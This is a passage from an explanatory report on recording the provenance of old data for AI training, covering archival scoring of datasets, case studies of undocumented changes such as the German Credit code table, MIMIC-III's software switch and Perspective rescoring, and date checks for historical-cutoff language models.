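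Mark Mudge, who works on digital heritage, supports keeping paradata but called the line between it and metadata a "distinction without a difference". The PROV model can already store much of the same information. According to a Meetup event notice, two staff members at the National Archives of Norway are building an *ontology* for paradata, a formal scheme of categories and relations that software can use. So some archivists also want their process records to be machine-readable.

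### Scoring datasets by archival criteria

In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues at the University of Toronto (2024) wrote criteria for assessing datasets, drawn from archives and from *data curation*, the management of data throughout its life. Three reviewers applied them to 25 datasets from NeurIPS. Six had no datasheet or similar document, and the makers of some others had altered the standard form and left out important details.

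The reviewers often disagreed, partly because of what the researchers call "false friends", words that the two fields use differently. One reviewer gave a dataset full marks for reliability because it had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan. Another gave it none because they took "reliability" to mean trustworthy content, as archivists do. Disagreements fell from 32 per cent in the training round to 7 per cent in the last. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop came from better criteria and how much from practice, and the reviewers also discussed their differences in the last round.

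It was also unclear how much of a dataset's history its makers should document when they had built on someone else's data. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a rule based on the chain of custody, under which makers document everything they did themselves and point to other people's documentation for the rest. This would suit legacy records well, because the developer who buys the forum's log can't vouch for what the moderators did but can account for its own cleaning.

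A second paper, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), reports the main results. It sampled 60 datasets published from 2021 to 2023 and used half of them to develop its 18 criteria. Two reviewers scored each of the other 30 datasets against these criteria, each of which had a minimum standard and a standard of excellence.

The best of the 30 datasets met 86 per cent of the minimum standards and the worst met 39 per cent. All 30 passed on purpose, suitability and reliability, and 93 per cent passed on collection, processing and annotation. None passed on environmental footprint or on "context awareness", which required the makers to include a statement about how their own position and background had shaped the data. A dataset that met all the other criteria would have scored 89 per cent, so the best one missed little else. The environmental criterion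 lowered every score, but a user who wants to know where old labels came from doesn't need a figure for carbon emissions.

The higher standard for reliability matters more for old data. One dataset of screen captures could meet the minimum standard by describing its source videos, but it fell short of excellence because nobody but its makers could get the videos to check. Legacy label sets often have the same problem because the labels survive but the material they were applied to is gone.

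The median share of minimum standards met fell from 78 per cent in 2021 to 67 per cent in 2022 and 61 per cent in 2023, although the conference added documentation requirements during those years. With about ten datasets a year, the decline could be due to chance, but it fits Maemura's view that requirements alone don't produce good documentation. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that scoring can lead to box-ticking, and that no document can replace talking to the people who made the data.

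### Scale, bias and refusal

The reviewers needed about an hour per dataset. At that rate, scoring the 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face in March 2023 would take one person about 12 working years, which a large AI company could easily afford. But reading the 365 million individual documents in C4, at one minute each, would take about 3,000 working years.

Archivists avoid much of this work by describing a folder or a series as a whole. That works for the forum, because one organisation made all the records and kept them in some order. It works much less well for a web crawl like C4, whose documents have a huge number of unrelated creators. Archival methods therefore seem best suited to company archives, old label sets and other collections with an identifiable creator. For web text, developers will probably have to settle for describing the largest sources and recording how their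 filters work.

Archives have gaps and biases of their own. Jo and Gebru note that archivists concentrated on governments and elites until social historians changed their priorities in the 1960s. Some gaps were made by the people who created the records, such as the Gestapo officers who burned their files at the end of the Second World War. Archivists also choose what to emphasise when they describe a collection, so hiring them wouldn't make a dataset's documentation neutral. Putting the writer's name and the date on each description would help later readers judge it as they would any other record.

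Some archivists object to treating archival collections as data. Caswell argued in a 2023 position paper that the conversion can strip records of their context and meaning. *Memory Institutions Meet AI* (Famularo and Denton, 2023) reports that museums and archives had mostly assumed that opening their collections as data was good, and discusses the risks of using those datasets in AI systems.

Better documentation can answer part of Caswell's objection by preserving some of the context, but it can't make an unwelcome use acceptable. Indigenous communities use Mukurtu, a system for managing their archives, to flag sensitive material and set their own rules for who may see, use and share each item. A developer who follows those rules will sometimes have to leave a well-documented record out of the training data.

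## What has gone wrong when changes in old data were not recorded?

Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from old data because of a faulty code table, a hospital's new software, X-rays from unknown sources, gaps in an archive, a scoring tool that changed, and a change in which books a collection included. In some of these cases, a short note from someone who already knew about the problem would have prevented the error. In others, nobody knew, or people had the information and didn't use it, so better documentation would at most have shortened the search for the cause. Most of the models involved are small and old by today's standards, but a newer model trained on the same data could make the same errors because the faults were in the data.

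### German Credit: a wrong code table

The German Credit data lists 1,000 loans that a German bank made between 1973 and 1975 and whether each borrower kept to the contract. It has been available since 1994 from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public library of datasets. Fairness researchers came to use it as a standard test of whether an algorithm treats men and women alike.

UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) stores most answers as short codes and lists what they mean, but much of that list was wrong. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a correction, based on a copy of the data from the University of Munich and on other German-language sources. The worst error for fairness research was in the variable that combines sex and marital status.

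| Code | Borrowers | Old meaning | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Man, divorced or separated | Man, divorced or separated |
| 2 | 310 | Woman, divorced, separated or married | Woman who is not single, or single man |
| 3 | 548 | Man, single | Man, married or widowed |
| 4 | 92 | Man, married or widowed | Woman, single |

Researchers who trusted the old list counted 310 women and 690 men. But the 92 people with code 4 were women, and code 2 mixes women with single men, so the real number of women could be from 92 to about 402. According to the corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), nobody can recover a borrower's sex from this variable.

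The damage is also hard to measure because there are no correct labels with which to rerun the old studies. Any comparison of men and women in this data is unreliable, however good the algorithm.

The old data showed signs of error. Under the old codes, 963 of the 1,000 borrowers were foreign workers and none was a single woman, which is hard to believe of a German bank's customers in the 1970s. In the corrected version, 37 were foreign workers. The old list of loan purposes includes the entry "(vacation - does not exist?)", so whoever compiled it had doubts.

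The correction also explained part of how the data were collected. The bank's bad loans were heavily oversampled, so the 30 per cent of bad loans in the file does not indicate how often its customers defaulted. Someone also changed the loan amounts in a way that kept their order, and nobody still knows what the change was or what the real amounts were.

A correct code table would have prevented the error, and the information needed to make one existed in German. The table wouldn't have revealed each borrower's sex, because the code itself combines two groups, but fairness researchers would have seen from it that they needed other data. The correction has also been slow to spread. UCI's old entry still has the old codes. In June 2022, two and a half years after the correction, a new copy of the 1994 version appeared on OpenML, a site for sharing datasets, as *credit-g* (Hofmann, 2022). At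 least one software package includes the corrected version, according to its page *South German Credit Data*.

### MIMIC-III: a hospital changes its software

MIMIC-III is a public database of intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, CareVue, with MetaVision, and every type of measurement got a new ID number. The ID for heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045.

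The makers of the database had described the switch, so strictly speaking it was documented, but users did not know the year in which each patient received care. To protect privacy, the makers had shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, to between 2100 and 2200. Researchers therefore mixed patients from all years, trained a model on some of them and tested it on the rest. This meant the training data included both numbering systems, whereas a model in use at the hospital in 2008 would have had no training examples with the new numbers.

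Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got permission to see the real years. They used 21,877 stays in intensive care to train and test four kinds of model that predicted, from the first 24 hours, whether the patient would die there. For each test year from 2003 on, they trained the models only on data from earlier years.

The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows how far each model's score fell between the first test year and its worst later year.

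| Model | Fall with the hospital's own codes | Fall with codes grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The performance of models that used the hospital's own codes dropped rapidly at the 2008 switch. The models received each measurement, whether it had been taken in that hour, and how long ago it was last taken. After the switch the old codes stopped appearing, so a patient with a full chart would have looked unmonitored. Most of the models did not recover quickly, even as they gained examples from the new system.

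The usual way of testing, which mixes all years together, had hidden this. The random forest scored 0.82 on that test, but it averaged 0.76 and varied far more when tested year by year.

The second column shows the results of a simple remedy in which Nestor and colleagues used expert knowledge to sort 181 measurement codes into 68 groups, so that both codes for heart rate, for instance, shared a group. Grouping the codes automatically by their written descriptions worked less well.

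A list matching old codes to new ones, written in 2008 by the people who made the switch, would probably have prevented most of the loss. Knowing the years alone would only have helped researchers notice it sooner. Users could have tested for the problem even without the years, because they could tell from the numbering which system recorded a stay. Another team had compared the two halves of the database in 2017, using them as a stand-in for two different hospitals. The successor database, MIMIC-IV, places each patient within a three-year range, which gives researchers a rough date but slightly reduces privacy.

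### COVID-19 X-rays: images from unknown sources

In 2020 many researchers tried to train models to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Few hospitals could release images quickly, so researchers relied on public collections, some of which included images copied from journal articles and websites. Images of people who were healthy or had other diseases usually came from older collections.

Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They found 2,212 studies, of which 62 passed their quality screening. They judged that none of the models in those 62 had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

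One problem they described was the "Frankenstein dataset", assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. A developer who trains a model on one such dataset and tests it on another may not realise that both contain the same X-rays, so the model's score is inflated by images it was trained on. Some studies also used X-rays of children aged one to five as their examples of ordinary pneumonia. Most of the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

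Later that year Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington trained models the way published studies had, with the COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. The models were almost perfect on new images from the same sources but did much worse on images from other hospitals. The researchers then used methods that highlight the parts of an image that affect a model's answer, and found that the models relied not only on the lungs but also on features such as the position of the patient's shoulders and the letters that radiographers place in the corner to mark left and right. These features differed between the sources, so they helped predict the label in the training data but not at a new hospital.

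What was missing was a record of which hospital took each image, who the patient was, and which collections the image had passed through. With that record, a developer could have removed the duplicates and seen that diagnosis was correlated with source, but the record would not have removed that correlation. If every positive image comes from one place and every negative image from another, a model cannot learn which differences are due to the disease, and someone has to collect both kinds of image from the same hospitals. Some of this information was available. The published description of that dataset included the children's ages, and researchers used the dataset anyway.

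A company archive could have a similar fault. Suppose a developer takes examples of good customer service from one closed firm and examples of bad service from another. A model trained on them might learn to tell the two firms' email signatures apart instead of learning to tell good service from bad.

### Reddit: gaps in a "complete" archive

In July 2015 Jason Baumgartner released a dataset meant to contain every public comment on Reddit. Researchers soon used it to study politics, hate speech and the spread of news.

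Reddit numbers its posts and comments consecutively, so Baumgartner's program could request every number in turn, 100 at a time. Reddit returned a marker in place of any comment a user had deleted, so the program should have received something for every public item. But it sometimes received nothing, and people who downloaded the archive had no list of these failures.

Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, found gaps in Reddit data by accident. They had plotted daily activity for a random sample of subreddits, Reddit's communities. In some of them, comments appeared before the first post, which can't happen on Reddit. They then looked for comments that referred to missing items and for breaks in the numbering.

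By their count, as many as 943,755 comments and 1,539,583 posts were missing up to February 2016. Some of these may have been in private communities or never existed, but 101,257 of the comments and 405,911 of the posts definitely existed. The higher figures are only 0.043 per cent of comments and 0.65 per cent of posts.

How much such small gaps matter depends on the question being studied. If each comment has a 0.043 per cent chance of being missing, a user with 97 comments has about a 4 per cent chance of a gap in their history, while a user with 1,600 comments has about a 50 per cent chance. The gaps were also clustered, with 1,755 subreddits missing at least a fifth of their posts and 78 missing at least a fifth of their comments. Comments were missing from the months before the Reddit blackout of 2015, when moderators closed their communities in protest. Researchers had used the archive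 to study that protest.

*The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a review of research on the site, argues that large studies can safely ignore the gaps in data from 2008 onward. A fresh copy of the data lacked the same items, so some of the breaks in the numbering may come from how the site works.

Gaffney and Matias rate the risk from missing data as minimal for machine learning if researchers only want examples of language and make no claims about Reddit's users. The makers of one hate-speech detector filled some of the gaps in their data and found no substantial difference in the detector's performance. However, a model that learns how a small community's moderators treat its members, rather than what hate speech looks like, could be more affected if a fifth of the posts are missing.

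Ordinary documentation would not have prevented this error, because Baumgartner believed the archive was complete, and any datasheet would have described it as complete. A log of the requests that returned nothing would have shortened the search from years to minutes. Once Gaffney and Matias contacted him, Baumgartner fetched what he could and filled the gaps up to February 2016. Copies that people had already shared may still have the gaps.

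New gaps opened afterwards. By June 2017, the number of potentially missing items had risen to 35.8 million comments and 27.8 million posts. In January 2021, Baumgartner's service stopped collecting comments for about two days during a surge of share trading organised on Reddit. *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021), a study of that surge, accounted for the interruption by retrieving 322,773 more comments directly from Reddit. Reddit restricted this kind of access in 2023, so someone who discovers an old gap today may be unable to fill it.

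One later study, *Emotional and cognitive changes surrounding online depression identity claims*, lists the gaps among its limitations. Another, *Under renovation*, studied moral language in 459 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2012. It didn't clean the posts and relied on the size of the sample to make up for noise. A large sample reduces random noise, but it can't correct for gaps in particular communities or months, if that copy of Reddit has them.

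### Perspective: a scoring tool that changed

Developers use toxicity scores to filter training text and to compare how models behave, so these scores are alignment-relevant data. Many of them come from Perspective, a free Google service that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a reader is to find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave the discussion. Google retrains the model from time to time but doesn't announce every update, and users can't go back to an older version.

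*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) tested how this had affected published results by sending old texts to the service again. It began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences that other researchers had scored by 2020. They had picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and split each sentence in two, so that a model could be prompted to continue the first half.

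| | Published scores (2020) | New scores (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| Prompts scoring above 0.5 ("toxic") | 21,744 | 11,676 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46 per cent on these counts (the paper's text gives 49), although the wording of the sentences had not changed.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" scored 0.87 in 2020, presumably because of its first word, and 0.01 in 2023. In the other direction, 232 prompts were newly rated toxic, including several with obscenities that the old version had missed. A developer who filtered training text with the 2020 scores would have thrown out a lot of harmless writing about Indonesian football, Indian companies and arthropods.

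The errors in research came from mixing old scores with new ones. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares language models, scored each model's replies for toxicity when it added the model and kept those scores. About six months after HELM's launch, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the replies of all 37 models. The share of replies rated toxic changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share fell only from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent. The least toxic models hardly moved. Cohere, whose research arm ran the study, made many of them.

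Methods for making models less toxic had the same problem, because researchers often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers. For example, the main score of UDDIA, a method published in late 2022, fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent on rescoring. This score is the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 replies to each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The older methods' scores fell too, but not all by the same proportion, and UDDIA compared less well with them than its paper had suggested.

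Researchers make a subtler error when they rescore the replies but keep the old labels for the prompts. About 10,000 prompts are still labelled toxic although the newer version rates them as harmless, and models tend to answer them harmlessly. The "toxic prompts" group is therefore easier than it should be, and the models look safer than they would if the same version had scored both prompts and replies.

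If every score had a date next to it, readers would have known not to compare scores from different years, but they still would not have known what the right comparison was. To work that out, Pozzobon and colleagues needed the texts themselves, which HELM and others had published. They recommend that researchers record when they scored each text and rescore everything they compare. They also suggest that benchmarks rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, to reveal any change in the tool.

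Developers now often use language models to do this kind of labelling, and companies update those models too. A developer who inherits labels from an unnamed version of ChatGPT can't use the same model to relabel the texts. Old human labels are no easier to redo, because the raters may be impossible to find and their standards may have changed.

### Google Books: a different mix of books

Google has published counts of how often words and short phrases appear each year in the millions of books it has digitised. Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021), in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, used these counts to ask whether whole societies can become more depressed. With the help of therapists, they drew up lists of phrases that may signal distorted thinking. The English list had 241, including "everyone thinks", "still feels" and "I am a".

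For each phrase and year, they divided the number of times the phrase appeared by the amount of text published, which they estimated from end-of-sentence punctuation. They then converted the result to a *z* score, the number of standard deviations above or below the phrase's own long-run average. In American books, the typical score fell for most of the 20th century, reached its lowest point in 1978 and then rose steeply, ending well above its level in either world war. The rise began in 1984 in Spanish and in 2007 in German.

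Three days after the paper appeared, the historian Benjamin Schmidt objected on Twitter that Google had just taken in different books. Broadstreet's *Friends Don’t Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) explains that Google scanned older books in libraries but got newer ones through agreements with publishers. The mix changed sharply around 2000, and the share of fiction rose a lot. The phrase "I am a" and speculation about what everyone thinks are far more common in novels than in legal treatises.

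An invented example shows how this could produce a trend. Suppose a phrase appears 100 times per million words in non-fiction and 200 times in fiction. If fiction grows from 10 to 40 per cent of the text, the phrase's overall frequency rises by 27 per cent, from 110 to 140 per million, even though neither fiction nor non-fiction authors use it more often.

The missing record would have described which books the collection contained and how they had got there. Google's 2009 and 2012 versions came with academic articles. But in a post quoted by Benzon (2021), Schmidt called the 2020 version, which Bollen and colleagues used, "basically undocumented", though he invited corrections. DeDeo similarly complained, in a commentary on another study, that Google had never made the collection's detailed composition public.

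Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald published the criticism formally as *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (2021). In *Reply to Schmidt et al* (Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues, 2021), the original team accepted that their phrases were about 43 per cent more common in fiction than in English overall. But they calculated that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by only 16 per cent between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they had found. They also removed all the books that Google classes as fiction and got almost the same curve.

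They also pointed out that 10,000 sets of randomly chosen phrases showed no such surge. This defence is weaker, because random phrases aren't especially common in fiction and so wouldn't be expected to rise with it.

The subtraction is good evidence that fiction alone doesn't explain the rise, provided that Google's label catches most of the fiction. It doesn't rule out other changes in what publishers supplied, such as more memoirs and self-help books, which are nonfiction but full of sentences about how people feel. The earlier decline in American books might also reflect a change in the mix of books, since *Ousiometrics* describes the English collection as clouded by a growing proportion of scientific literature. Nobody outside Google can settle these questions without a list of the books.

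Reprints also cause trouble because they put old language under a new date. In *Biblio bizarre*, Schmidt showed that one publisher of reprints had a large presence among the books of 2008. According to Broadstreet, Schmidt also noticed that "thou", "thy" and "thee" became more common around 2016.

A yearly breakdown of the books by source and type might well have prevented this dispute. Bollen and colleagues had already tried to rule out effects of the sample, so they would presumably have used a breakdown if one had existed. Without it, the best check is an independent source. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* acknowledges that Google's choice of books could affect its results, and reports the same trends in the *New York Times*. *Who you are or what you have* uses newspapers and magazines as well as Google Books to trace changes in language from 1980 to 2019, a period that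 includes the change in sources.

In April 2024, 404 Media reported that Google Books was indexing books written by AI, and these books could end up in later versions of its word counts. The counts available at the time stopped at 2019. If Google adds later years without marking such books, a historian could mistake the effect of AI-written text for a change in how people write.

### Who had the missing information

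In five of the six cases, someone already had most of the information that users lacked.

| Data | Missing record | Who had it | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Correct code table | German-language sources | Prevented the error |
| MIMIC-III | Years of care, and a list matching old codes to new | The database's makers had the years; nobody had published a full list | The years would have shortened the search; the list would have prevented most of the loss |
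| COVID-19 X-rays | Origin of each image | Often the hospital or first publisher | Revealed the fault but not repaired it |
| Reddit | Log of failed requests | Nobody | Shortened the search |
| Perspective | Version and date of each score | Google and the researchers who did the scoring | Warned users, who would still have had to rescore |
| Google Books | List of books by source and type | Google | Probably prevented the dispute, or settled it quickly |

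This is fairly encouraging for a developer who buys old records, because asking the right person is much easier than reconstructing the answer later. It is also a reason to ask early, while the developer can still find a closed company's staff.

However, making the information available was often not enough. Anyone who looked could have found the MIMIC-III switch, the ages of the children in the X-rays and Google's warning that Perspective scores could change. But researchers had deadlines and a convenient file, and the standard way of testing a model gave them no reason to worry. Documentation would probably help more if developers had to show how they had used it, for example by testing a model separately on records from before and after a known change.

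The time it took to find these faults varied widely. Schmidt took three days to object to the Google Books paper, while the German Credit codes went uncorrected at UCI for 25 years. In each case, the person who found the fault had evidence from outside the file or knew what the data ought to look like. Grömping had the German sources, Nestor and colleagues had the real years, DeGrave's team had images from other hospitals, and Gaffney and Matias knew that a comment can't come before its post.

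Since somebody caught the problem in each of these six cases, they can't show how often undocumented changes mislead people. The true rate could be low, or it could be high with most faults still undiscovered. Many researchers used the data in all six cases and, except for the books behind Google's counts, could examine it for themselves. Faults may be harder to catch in a private archive sold to one developer, where perhaps a dozen people look at the data, all of them trying to finish a model.

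## How much missing provenance can be recovered from the data itself?

Old text usually contains enough clues to date it roughly, and a series of old numbers often shows when something about it changed. A developer can use this evidence to correct a wrong catalogue entry or to work out which month's memos to look for. It rarely shows who made the records or what instructions they followed.

### Why some models need exact dates

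Some developers train language models only on text from before a chosen date, to keep out later information. Historians hope to use such models to study a period, and AI researchers can test whether the models predict later events. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even one later physics textbook in the training data could spoil that test.

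*Temporal leakage* occurs when a corpus with a cutoff date includes text from after that date. It can make a model look like a good forecaster when it is only repeating facts from its training text. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses the example of a model that is given a 2021 statement from the committee that sets US interest rates. If the model's training text runs past 2022, that text may already show that inflation rose that year. A few misdated documents therefore matter much more in a corpus with a strict cutoff than in ProgressGym, which sorts its texts by century.

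### Checking the dates of a Polish corpus

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes in unusual detail how to check dates. Its corpus contains about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Most of it is scanned newspapers and magazines from the Internet Archive, and a small part comes from Wolne Lektury, an online library of transcribed literature. Kocur started with 298,102 files, nearly all chosen by their catalogue dates, and excluded 3,733 before training any models.

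The main check was a search for words that shouldn't appear in a text from 1918 or earlier. Many obvious candidates were useless. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane were in print by 1918. Even "Polish People's Republic", the name of the later communist state, appears in political agitation from 1905 to 1907. Kocur read candidate words in context and rejected more than he accepted. As a control, he counted words that sound modern but belong to the period. "Telefon" was in 72,719 files, so searching for it would have wrongly excluded about a quarter of the collection.

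The words that survived include "Hitler", "Gestapo" and signs of modern publishing such as "copyright" and ISBNs. Any one of these was enough to exclude a document. "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents.

Other words were weaker evidence. A web address may only be a library's watermark on a genuine old page, and 3,021 documents still contain "http" after the cleaning. So Kocur counted such words as evidence only if the document's spelling also looked modern. Many Polish nouns once had two accepted spellings, such as *komisya* and *komisja* (commission), until rules issued in 1918 made the second standard. He calculated the share of these nouns in each document that had the newer spelling.

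The share was between 0.88 and 1 in confirmed later texts, but it was also 0.98 in *Dziennik Polski*, a genuine Lwów newspaper of the period. In *Gazeta Lwowska*, from the same city, it was 0.05. Spelling differed between periodicals, so a rule based on spelling alone would have discarded whole newspapers.

Years mentioned in the text had a similar problem. A 19th-century encyclopedia seems to mention 1989 because text-recognition software misread 1289. Some late dates were real, such as the final repayment of a 1908 loan in 1968, or the 1953 setting of a comic story from 1905. Kocur kept 249 documents that had three or more late years but mostly old spelling, and published a list of them for others to review.

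| Evidence | Rule for excluding a document | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly later words | Exclude outright | 450 |
| Signs of modern publishing | Exclude outright | 900 |
| Weaker words and web addresses | Newer spelling in at least 50% of cases | 1,532 |
| Years after 1918 | Two, with at least 80% newer spelling, or three, with at least 20% | 525 |
| Wolne Lektury's catalogue | Later literary period, or a later translation found by hand | 277 |
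| Internet Archive's records | Scan from a modern lending collection | 13 |
| Duplicates | All but the longest copy | 418 |
| Reading by hand | Empty, or clearly later | 33 |

Some documents met several of these rules, so the numbers add up to more than 3,733.

A modern book may contain none of the words on the list, so Kocur looked up the Internet Archive's records for 3,978 documents that had not come from Polish digital libraries. Thirteen were scans from lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. They are the best argument for checking more than one field of a catalogue, because the date field had flagged none of them. The useful clue was the collection holding each scan, which an archivist would call part of its custody history.

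Kocur then read some of the documents that had narrowly passed and found one more leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920. It had two late dates, but only 68 per cent of its spellings were the newer kind, so the 80 per cent rule had not excluded it.

### What the checks missed

The remaining known leakage is in the transcribed literature from Wolne Lektury. The library modernises spelling and adds ISBNs, so neither spelling nor ISBNs can be used to date its texts. Kocur relied instead on the library's classification by literary period, which describes the original work and not the translation. After training the models, he checked the library's records and found 90 documents that were certainly later, including 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s.

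Those 90 documents make up 0.04 per cent of the corpus. Kocur got an upper limit of 0.38 per cent by treating a text as late if the person responsible for its Polish wording, whether author or translator, was still alive after 1918. The true figure is probably well below that, because many of those people must also have written before 1918. But Wolne Lektury supplies only about 0.7 per cent of the corpus, so later text makes up at least roughly a twentieth of that source and could be as much as half.

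Nobody has a comparable estimate for the scanned newspapers. They could still include later texts that contain no modern words or late dates. To get rid of tables and failed scans, Kocur's software had already dropped lines with too few ordinary words, and those lines contained 47 per cent of the four-digit numbers from 1919 to 2029. Many were probably prices or quantities, but some would have been dates that could have helped identify later texts. It seems safer to check dates before cleaning, or at least to keep the uncleaned text.

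There is some evidence that the filtering worked anyway. Kocur measured how surprising the trained models found later terms, in *bits per byte*:

bits per byte = −log₂ *P*(text) / number of bytes in the text

*P*(text) is the probability the model gives to the text, so a higher score means the text is more surprising to the model. The largest model scored 0.89 on 14 terms from the period and 3.95 on 14 later ones. The later terms came from the list used to exclude documents, so Kocur also tried 14 that weren't on it, such as the Polish words for penicillin and helicopter. These scored 4.00, so they were about as surprising to the model as the later terms on the list. When prompted about the fall of the Berlin Wall, the model gave the date as 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

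### Talkie and the 1913 model

Talkie is a larger English model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report that when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several New Deal laws. They attribute this to imperfect filtering of the training text. They also describe models of this kind as "contamination-free by construction", but that can only be true if the training texts are dated correctly.

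Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced some of the post-1913 information that had leaked into their model. They trained it on 54 billion tokens dated from 1700 to 1913, almost 98 per cent of them from books in Harvard's libraries, and removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. But the model could still state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

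The likely sources were a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, and one of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The catalogue's date for a book was the year of printing, but for a series it could be the year the series started, so later volumes passed the filter. The dates were correct, and anyone who knew what the date field meant could have avoided the problem. Luo and colleagues couldn't trace another leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

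To see how common leaks were, they asked several models about 1,744 historical events. On the strict measure, a model had to give the right year and add a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The lenient measure required only the detail. The table gives the percentage of events on which each model succeeded, with the strict score first.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
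|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base version | 1930 | 2.9 / 8.8 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| 1913 model, base version | 1913 | 0.9 / 6.1 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| 1913 model, chat version tuned on the most examples | 1913 | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts | 1875 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

A low score on later events is weak evidence that a corpus is clean, because a model that can't recall events from its own period will recall little about later ones, even if the corpus contains them. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage, but it can recall almost nothing. Talkie's chat version scored zero on the strict measure, although its makers had already published the answer about Roosevelt.

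Talkie's chat version leaked more than its base version on the lenient measure. Perhaps it is only better at answering questions, since its score on earlier events rose much more. But its extra training could also have brought in modern ideas. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the makers trained it on examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, then used a language model to judge its replies. Luo and colleagues argue that feedback from a modern AI inevitably passes on modern habits of language and behaviour. If so, even perfect dates for the training documents wouldn't keep those habits out of the model.

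Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model in the summer of 2026. Researchers who tested historical models later that year were still using the 13-billion-parameter version.

### Dating a passage by its style

When a document has no reliable date and mentions no datable events, its style may still help date it. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a date predictor as part of a test of how well language models imitate writing from 1831 to 1930. They trained it on passages from a collection of 4,325 texts published between 1700 and 2020, and made sure no author's work appeared in both the training and test data.

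The predictor doesn't choose a single year. It spreads its probability over 36 ten-year periods, and the researchers score the result with the *continuous ranked probability score*:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the probability that the passage dates from year *x* or earlier, and *H*(*x*) is 0 before the true year and 1 from then on. If the predictor put all its probability on 1907 for a passage from 1880, the score would be 27 years. The more tightly it concentrated its probability around 1880, the lower the score would be. The average score for passages from 1831 to 1930 was 16.7 years.

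That is good enough to spot a modern introduction in a Victorian novel, but not to enforce a cutoff date, because a passage from 1920 could easily look like one from 1910. Whole books should be easier to date than the short passages in this test, because a developer can combine many predictions. But if an elderly author writes in the style of their youth, every page will seem older than it is, and averaging won't correct the error. Style also reflects when someone wrote a text, not when a publisher printed it, so it can help find reprints filed under the wrong century but can't distinguish a first edition from a later one.

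Underwood and colleagues also treat the predicted date as inconclusive on its own. They compare each passage with genuine ones of similar length and date to see whether the error in its predicted date is a normal size. Anyone dating old records this way should probably do the same.

A date predictor also can't tell whether a text is genuine. The researchers asked language models to write in the style of particular years and scored the results from 0 to 100, where 100 means the predictor's errors were like those it made on authentic passages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3. Talkie's chat version, which was supposedly trained on nothing later than 1930, scored 87.7.

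### Checking dates against outside records

Some dating errors are far too small to detect from writing style. Arunkumar and colleagues collected 429 statements and sets of minutes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, released between 2000 and 2026. They found 28 files of minutes stored under the date of a conference call, 3 to 66 days before the Federal Reserve published them. These errors gave a forecasting system minutes that had not yet been published on two of its 150 test dates and in 13 places in its training data.

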